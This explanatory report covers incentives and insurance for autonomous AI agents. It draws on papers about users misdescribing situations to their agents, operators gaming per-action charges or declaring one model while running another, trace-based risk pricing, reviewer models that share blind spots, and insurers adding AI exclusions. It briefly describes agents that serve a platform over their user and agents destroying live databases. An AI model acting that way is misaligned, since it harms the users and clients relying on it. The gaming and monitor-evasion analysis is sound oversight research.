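*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, July 2026) examines when people should be honest with the automated agents that act for them. The user gives the agent a description, and the agent acts on it. Dube proves that the most a user can gain by lying is the difference between the best result the agent would achieve after any description and the result it achieves after an honest one. Honesty is therefore the user's best strategy exactly when an honest description leads the agent to the best action it would take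 after any description. Dube calls such an agent loyal.

An agent can be loyal under one payment rule and not under another. Suppose an agent always bids the value its user states. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, the user does best by stating their true value. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the user does better by stating a lower value.

Limits on an agent's behavior can also reward clients for overstating what an item is worth to them. Dube tested 25 commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in an auction where the winner paid its own bid and the best bid was half the item's value to the client. Without telling the models, Dube then reduced the part of every bid above 40 by 60%. For an item worth 200, a bid of 100 became 64, and the client could bring it back to 100 by claiming the item was worth 380. With every model,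 clients could gain by overstating their values, and the most profitable claims averaged 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value.

When Dube instead let five models choose from a list of allowed bids, honest descriptions worked best for four of them. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose bids that were too high. Dube invented the reduction, so the experiment doesn't measure the models' real safety training. Dube also proves that if a limit keeps an honest user's agent from its single best action, but some other description would still produce that action, the user has a reason to lie.

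The same can happen with quotes. Suppose A's operator uses a model that subtracts 20 points from every estimate as a precaution. Under Porter's rule, A would state 70% instead of 90%, offer a surplus of $60 and lose the job to B. Its operator could recover the expected $15 profit by deceiving the model with an exaggerated record of past successes, so that it states the accurate 90%.

If the client pays more for higher claims, an agent loyal to its operator will exaggerate because the operator profits. The client therefore needs a payment rule that rewards the operator for honest quotes, and an agent that acts in the operator's interest.

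An operator can test its side of this arrangement by giving the agent many descriptions of the same situation and checking whether any false one earns more than the truthful one. The operator would have to repeat the test after each significant change to the model, since an update can change how the agent responds. Dube notes that an agent supplied by a platform may serve the platform instead of its user, and leaves open how anyone could certify which one it serves.

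## What can a client or underwriter check without taking the agent's word?

A client or underwriter can base its price on what it can observe for itself, such as the commands the agent runs and how earlier jobs turned out. The agent's forecast then matters less, but this also gives the operator a reason to manipulate the evidence.

### Five ways to game a charge on actions

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyzes a contract that charges the operator for every action with outside effects, such as a refund or a write to a database. Before the action runs, a program calculates the charge and compares it with the operator's remaining budget. If the budget is too small, the program replaces the action with a safe default or refers it to a person. Chen lists five ways to game this contract, with a remedy for each.

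| What the operator does | What closes the loophole |
|---|---|
| Splits a large action into small ones | The charge depends on the running total |
| Picks the safe default after seeing the charge | The contract fixes the default in advance |
| Spreads actions over new sessions, companies or categories | The underwriter adds up everything under common control |
| Uses a model whose commands are often unreadable | Unreadable commands go to a person, and the operator pays a fee |
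| Declares one model and runs another | The operator pays a penalty if the agent's behavior doesn't match the declared model |

The first remedy works because the charge for an action is the amount it adds to a total, so ten small steps together cost the same as one large one. The second matters because the program prices each action against the default. An operator that could choose the default afterward would pick a risky one to lower the action's price.

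Chen illustrates the third with an agent that issues $1,000 in customer refunds. The first $100 in each account is free, and after that the operator pays 50 cents per dollar. Putting all the refunds through one account would cost $450, but splitting them evenly across ten new sessions, each with its own account, would cost nothing. Under the aggregation clause, the underwriter adds the sessions together and charges 50 cents on every dollar, or $500, however the operator divides the refunds. The clause works only if the underwriter can find out that the ten sessions have the same owner, which Chen assumes.

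Chen also describes a sixth loophole that the contract leaves open. The safety margin in the charges comes from a set of test actions, and an operator that chooses those actions can choose safe ones. To prevent this, the underwriter would probably have to sample the test actions itself.

### Looking safe by failing early

An agent has to write its commands in a fixed format. If it gets the format wrong, the command doesn't run and there is nothing to charge for. In a pilot with six runs, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands in every run. On the same task, GPT-4.1 mini produced valid commands and caused an average loss of $1,080 per run. An underwriter who counted only the damage would rate Kimi as the safer model. In a larger test with 25 runs, Kimi's rate of invalid output was 35.6%, still by far the highest of any model.

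Chen calculates how this affects an operator's choice of model. The average charge for a valid action is about $7,131. Suppose the action is worth $1,350 to the operator and an invalid command costs it $500 in delays. The operator then loses about $5,780 on each valid action but only $500 on each invalid one, so the broken model is cheaper to use. The fee for an invalid command would have to be at least the difference, about $5,280, to reverse this.

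The calculation uses the pilot's 100% failure rate. At 35.6%, the operator would lose about $3,900 per action with Kimi, still less than with the reliable model, and the required fee would be the same. A bigger problem is that the operator loses money on every valid action, so it would probably refuse the contract before looking for a broken model. The charge is high because it is a cautious reserve, about five times the average loss from a destructive action. The incentive is more plausible for an operator that profits from most actions and whose agent tends to fail on the few with the highest charges.

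### What a lie about the model should cost

Suppose an operator declares a reliable model, gets a lower price and runs a cheaper, riskier one. If the lie gains it g dollars, the underwriter detects it with probability q, and the penalty is k, then lying pays whenever g is greater than q × k. The smallest penalty that removes the gain is therefore

k = g / q.

If an operator gains $500 from a lie and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $5,000 to deter it. Chen proves this minimum and shows that the gain, g, must include any discount on the premium as well as the lower charges. When several kinds of operator could tell the same lie, the penalty has to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to chance of detection, which may not be the one with the most to gain. For example, a penalty of $2,500 is enough to deter an operator that gains $2,000 but has an 80% chance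 of being caught.

Deterring the $500 lie takes a penalty of $50,000 if the chance of detection is 1%, and $500,000 if it is 0.1%. If the underwriter can never detect the lie, the expected penalty is zero however large k is. The underwriter then has to improve its checks, stop offering a lower price for the model it can't verify, or accept that some operators will lie.

The formula assumes that the underwriter never accuses an honest operator. But the underwriter detects lies by comparing the agent's rates of invalid output and attempted damage with the declared model's normal rates, so honest operators will sometimes look guilty by chance. If that happens 5% of the time, lying raises the chance of a penalty only from 5% to 10%, and the penalty has to double to $10,000. Honest operators would then pay an average of $500 each in penalties they don't deserve. Waiting for more data reduces false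 accusations, but telling two low failure rates apart can take thousands of jobs. Limited liability also weakens the penalty, since an operator with only $1,000 to lose and a 10% chance of detection will tell any lie worth more than $100.

Chen's penalty applies to what the operator reports about its model, which is either true or false for the whole contract. The penalty doesn't help with the boat firm's quote, because a single failure can't prove an 80% estimate false.

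### Pricing from the agent's log

An underwriter can also estimate risk from a trace, the log of what an agent did. Xu and colleagues use fixed rules to turn a trace into an expected loss, so a customer or claims adjuster can check each step. The rules classify each logged action, for example as reading, writing or deleting. They then score it on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how early it comes and how clearly a loss would be the agent's fault, and multiply the result by how hard the action is to undo. A formula converts the scores into a chance of a claim. The expected loss is that chance times the average payout under the policy, with a discount if the cause would be hard to prove. The payout depends on client data, such as the value of the assets the agent can reach.

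Their worked example is similar to the boat firm's job. An agent must repair code and run a migration on a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files, so they score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081, and running the migration without a trial scores 0.621. The method gives 60% weight to the average score and 40% to the worst action's score, for a total of 0.29. The formula converts this into a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Charges for very bad outcomes and administration bring the premium to $12,324.

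The estimate stays below 6% until the migration, which would raise it to 22.6%. If the policy requires a review above 15%, the underwriter can stop the agent before it runs the migration. But these numbers depend heavily on details of the formula. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues average the worst fifth of the actions instead of taking the single worst. That would lower the final estimate to about 13%, which is too low to trigger a review.

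The first test of the method used 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for all customers missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. However, the simulation generated each action's risk score by adding noise to the job's true chance of failure, so the traces were bound to be informative.

Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the risk score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.637. A simple model based only on which tools the agent used scored 0.658, and a neural network using the sequence of tools scored 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because it shows which action raised the price.

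Another test applied prices based on some types of customer to a type that had been left out. For software companies, the average error was $271, compared with $4,067 for a flat price. But the method's own rules also produced the "true" losses in this test, so the small error mostly shows that the method is consistent with itself. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they reviewed unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but doesn't establish the dollar amounts.

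A flat price is also easy to improve on, because the simulated customers have average assets ranging from $2,000 to $250,000 and an underwriter could adjust for that without reading the logs. The more interesting question is whether traces improve on a price that already reflects the customer and the type of task, and answering it requires data from real claims.

To quote a price, the underwriter needs traces from earlier jobs, because the new job hasn't produced any. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past work. The boat firm should also have its database record the commands it receives, since an operator that keeps the only log could leave entries out.

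### Records, tests, reviewers and collateral

Other checks don't require a score for every action. The table compares four of them on the boat firm's job, again assuming a 0.5% risk of a $5,000 loss.

| Check | What it takes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | 598 jobs without a loss, to show that the risk is below 0.5% | New company names, model updates |
| Outside test | About $600 in tokens for each version of the agent | Different conditions, or a different model, in live work |
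| Second-model review | About 50 cents, plus $80 each time an engineer has to check | Mistakes that both models make |
| Collateral | About $41 to tie up $5,000 for a month | Many losses at once |

A track record is easy to collect, but disasters are so rare that it takes a long record to show that the risk is low. An agent with a 0.5% risk of disaster per job would still complete 598 jobs without one 5% of the time, so it takes at least that many disaster-free jobs to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence. An operator that does 100 migrations a month and changes its model every two months has only 200 jobs per version, and 200 jobs without a disaster only rule out a risk above about 1.5%. Combining the versions gives a longer record, but it assumes that the updates didn't change the risk.

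Without waiting for proof, the underwriter can start from an average for similar agents and adjust it as results come in. If it gives the 0.5% average as much weight as 200 jobs, then 200 clean jobs lower its estimate to 0.25% and the premium from $30 to $15.

An operator with a bad record can start again under a new name. If a loss raises its premium from $30 to $60 a job, a new name saves it $30,000 over 1,000 jobs. The underwriter can remove this gain by charging every newcomer $60 until it has built up a record, but honest newcomers then pay for other operators' losses.

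An outside tester can build up a record faster by running the agent on hundreds of copies of a database. At $1 each, 598 trials cost far too much for one $1.75 job, but only 6 cents per job if the agent goes on to do 10,000. Even an agent whose true risk is 0.25%, half the limit, would pass by completing all 598 trials without a loss only 22% of the time. The operator may also submit one model for testing and deploy another. Testers can't always get access to the model, either. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access and public benchmarks have become too easy.

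A second model can review the agent's commands before they run. If it catches four in five of the destructive ones, it would save $20 of the $25 expected loss. A review costs about 50 cents, based on the bug-hunting reviews on SWE-bench Pro, and Xu and colleagues put the cost of a human check at a software company at $80. At those prices, the reviewer is worth using only if it sends fewer than about 24% of jobs to a human.

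Xu and colleagues' panel of AI reviewers flagged 51.3% of 1,000 real coding traces for review, which would cost an average of $41 per job. Their trace-based rule flagged 18.8%, which would cost $15 per job. Both reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, though these losses again come from the rules and assume that a review works.

Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss one in five destructive commands would together miss one in 25 if their errors were independent. If both miss the same harmless-looking commands, together they still miss one in five. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment shared most of their errors.

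Collateral is the only one of the four that pays for the damage. It also works without an accurate probability, since a client holding $5,000 is covered whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. But if the operator's cost of capital is 10% a year, tying up $5,000 for a month costs $41, which is more than the expected loss and over 20 times the fee for the job. A shorter period costs less but may end before the firm notices missing records.

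An operator would therefore like to use one deposit for many jobs. This is reasonable if losses are rare and unrelated. But if a faulty update makes the agent destroy 100 databases in one night, the same $5,000 has to cover $500,000 in losses. A premium that includes a discount for collateral has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues calculate that, for the migration in their example, a discount in the style of the Agentic Risk Standard would lower the premium to about $3,732, below the expected loss of $6,453. The underwriter can afford that only if the collateral is available to cover the rest.

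### How insurers treat agents in late 2026

Many businesses have never bought insurance for AI agents but may have some cover through their ordinary policies, most of which predate agents. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist cover, estimated with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in these ordinary policies, where nobody had priced the risk.

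Insurers are now removing some of this cover. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, and in July it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents. Some of the new wording is broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse to pay even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved.

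AIG said it had no current plans to use the AI exclusion it had filed. But the standard exclusion was in wide use by September (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). In October, Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that brokers had started telling clients to check what coverage they still have. John Doyle, the head of Marsh, the largest broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

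Cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August. The insurer QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

That may not help the boat firm, because cyber policies are usually written for security events, such as break-ins, and the firm gave the agent permission to write to its database. If the agent then deletes the data, there is no attacker and perhaps no unauthorized access. Armilla AI's chief executive told Reuters that these are the harder cases. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event at all. CSIS adds that coverage may depend on how a policy defines "user", since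 a definition limited to employees and contractors could leave out an agent.

Specialist policies cover more of these risks, but the market for them is still small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. AXA XL's generative AI cover is for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a firm that uses someone else's service wouldn't qualify.

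Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. On December 2, Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported that the cyber insurer Coalition had added wording that explicitly covers some AI risks. But Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it, according to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026).

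They are cautious partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an underwriter insures 10,000 migrations like the boat firm's at $30 each. It collects $300,000 and expects 50 losses, or $250,000 in claims. If the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed $325,000. But if a faulty model update raises every customer's risk to 10%, the underwriter faces 1,000 losses and owes $5 million. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the update affects the new customers too. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

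None of the policies in these accounts bases its price on an agent's estimate of its own risk. aiSure comes closest because it starts from a stated level of performance, but the insurer and the customer agree on that figure, and Munich Re has evaluated at least one insured model itself. For agents, Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends pricing by what the agent has permission to do, who must approve its actions and which systems it can change, using scenarios in place of the missing loss data. An insurer following this advice would ask the boat firm whether the agent can write to the live database, and wouldn't need any information from the agent.

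Underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about how customers govern their AI, but an insurer that relies on the answers is still taking the customer's word. CSIS notes that cyber insurers never developed good ways to verify what customers told them about their security. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, the organizers found that insurers didn't always know whether a customer was using AI at all.
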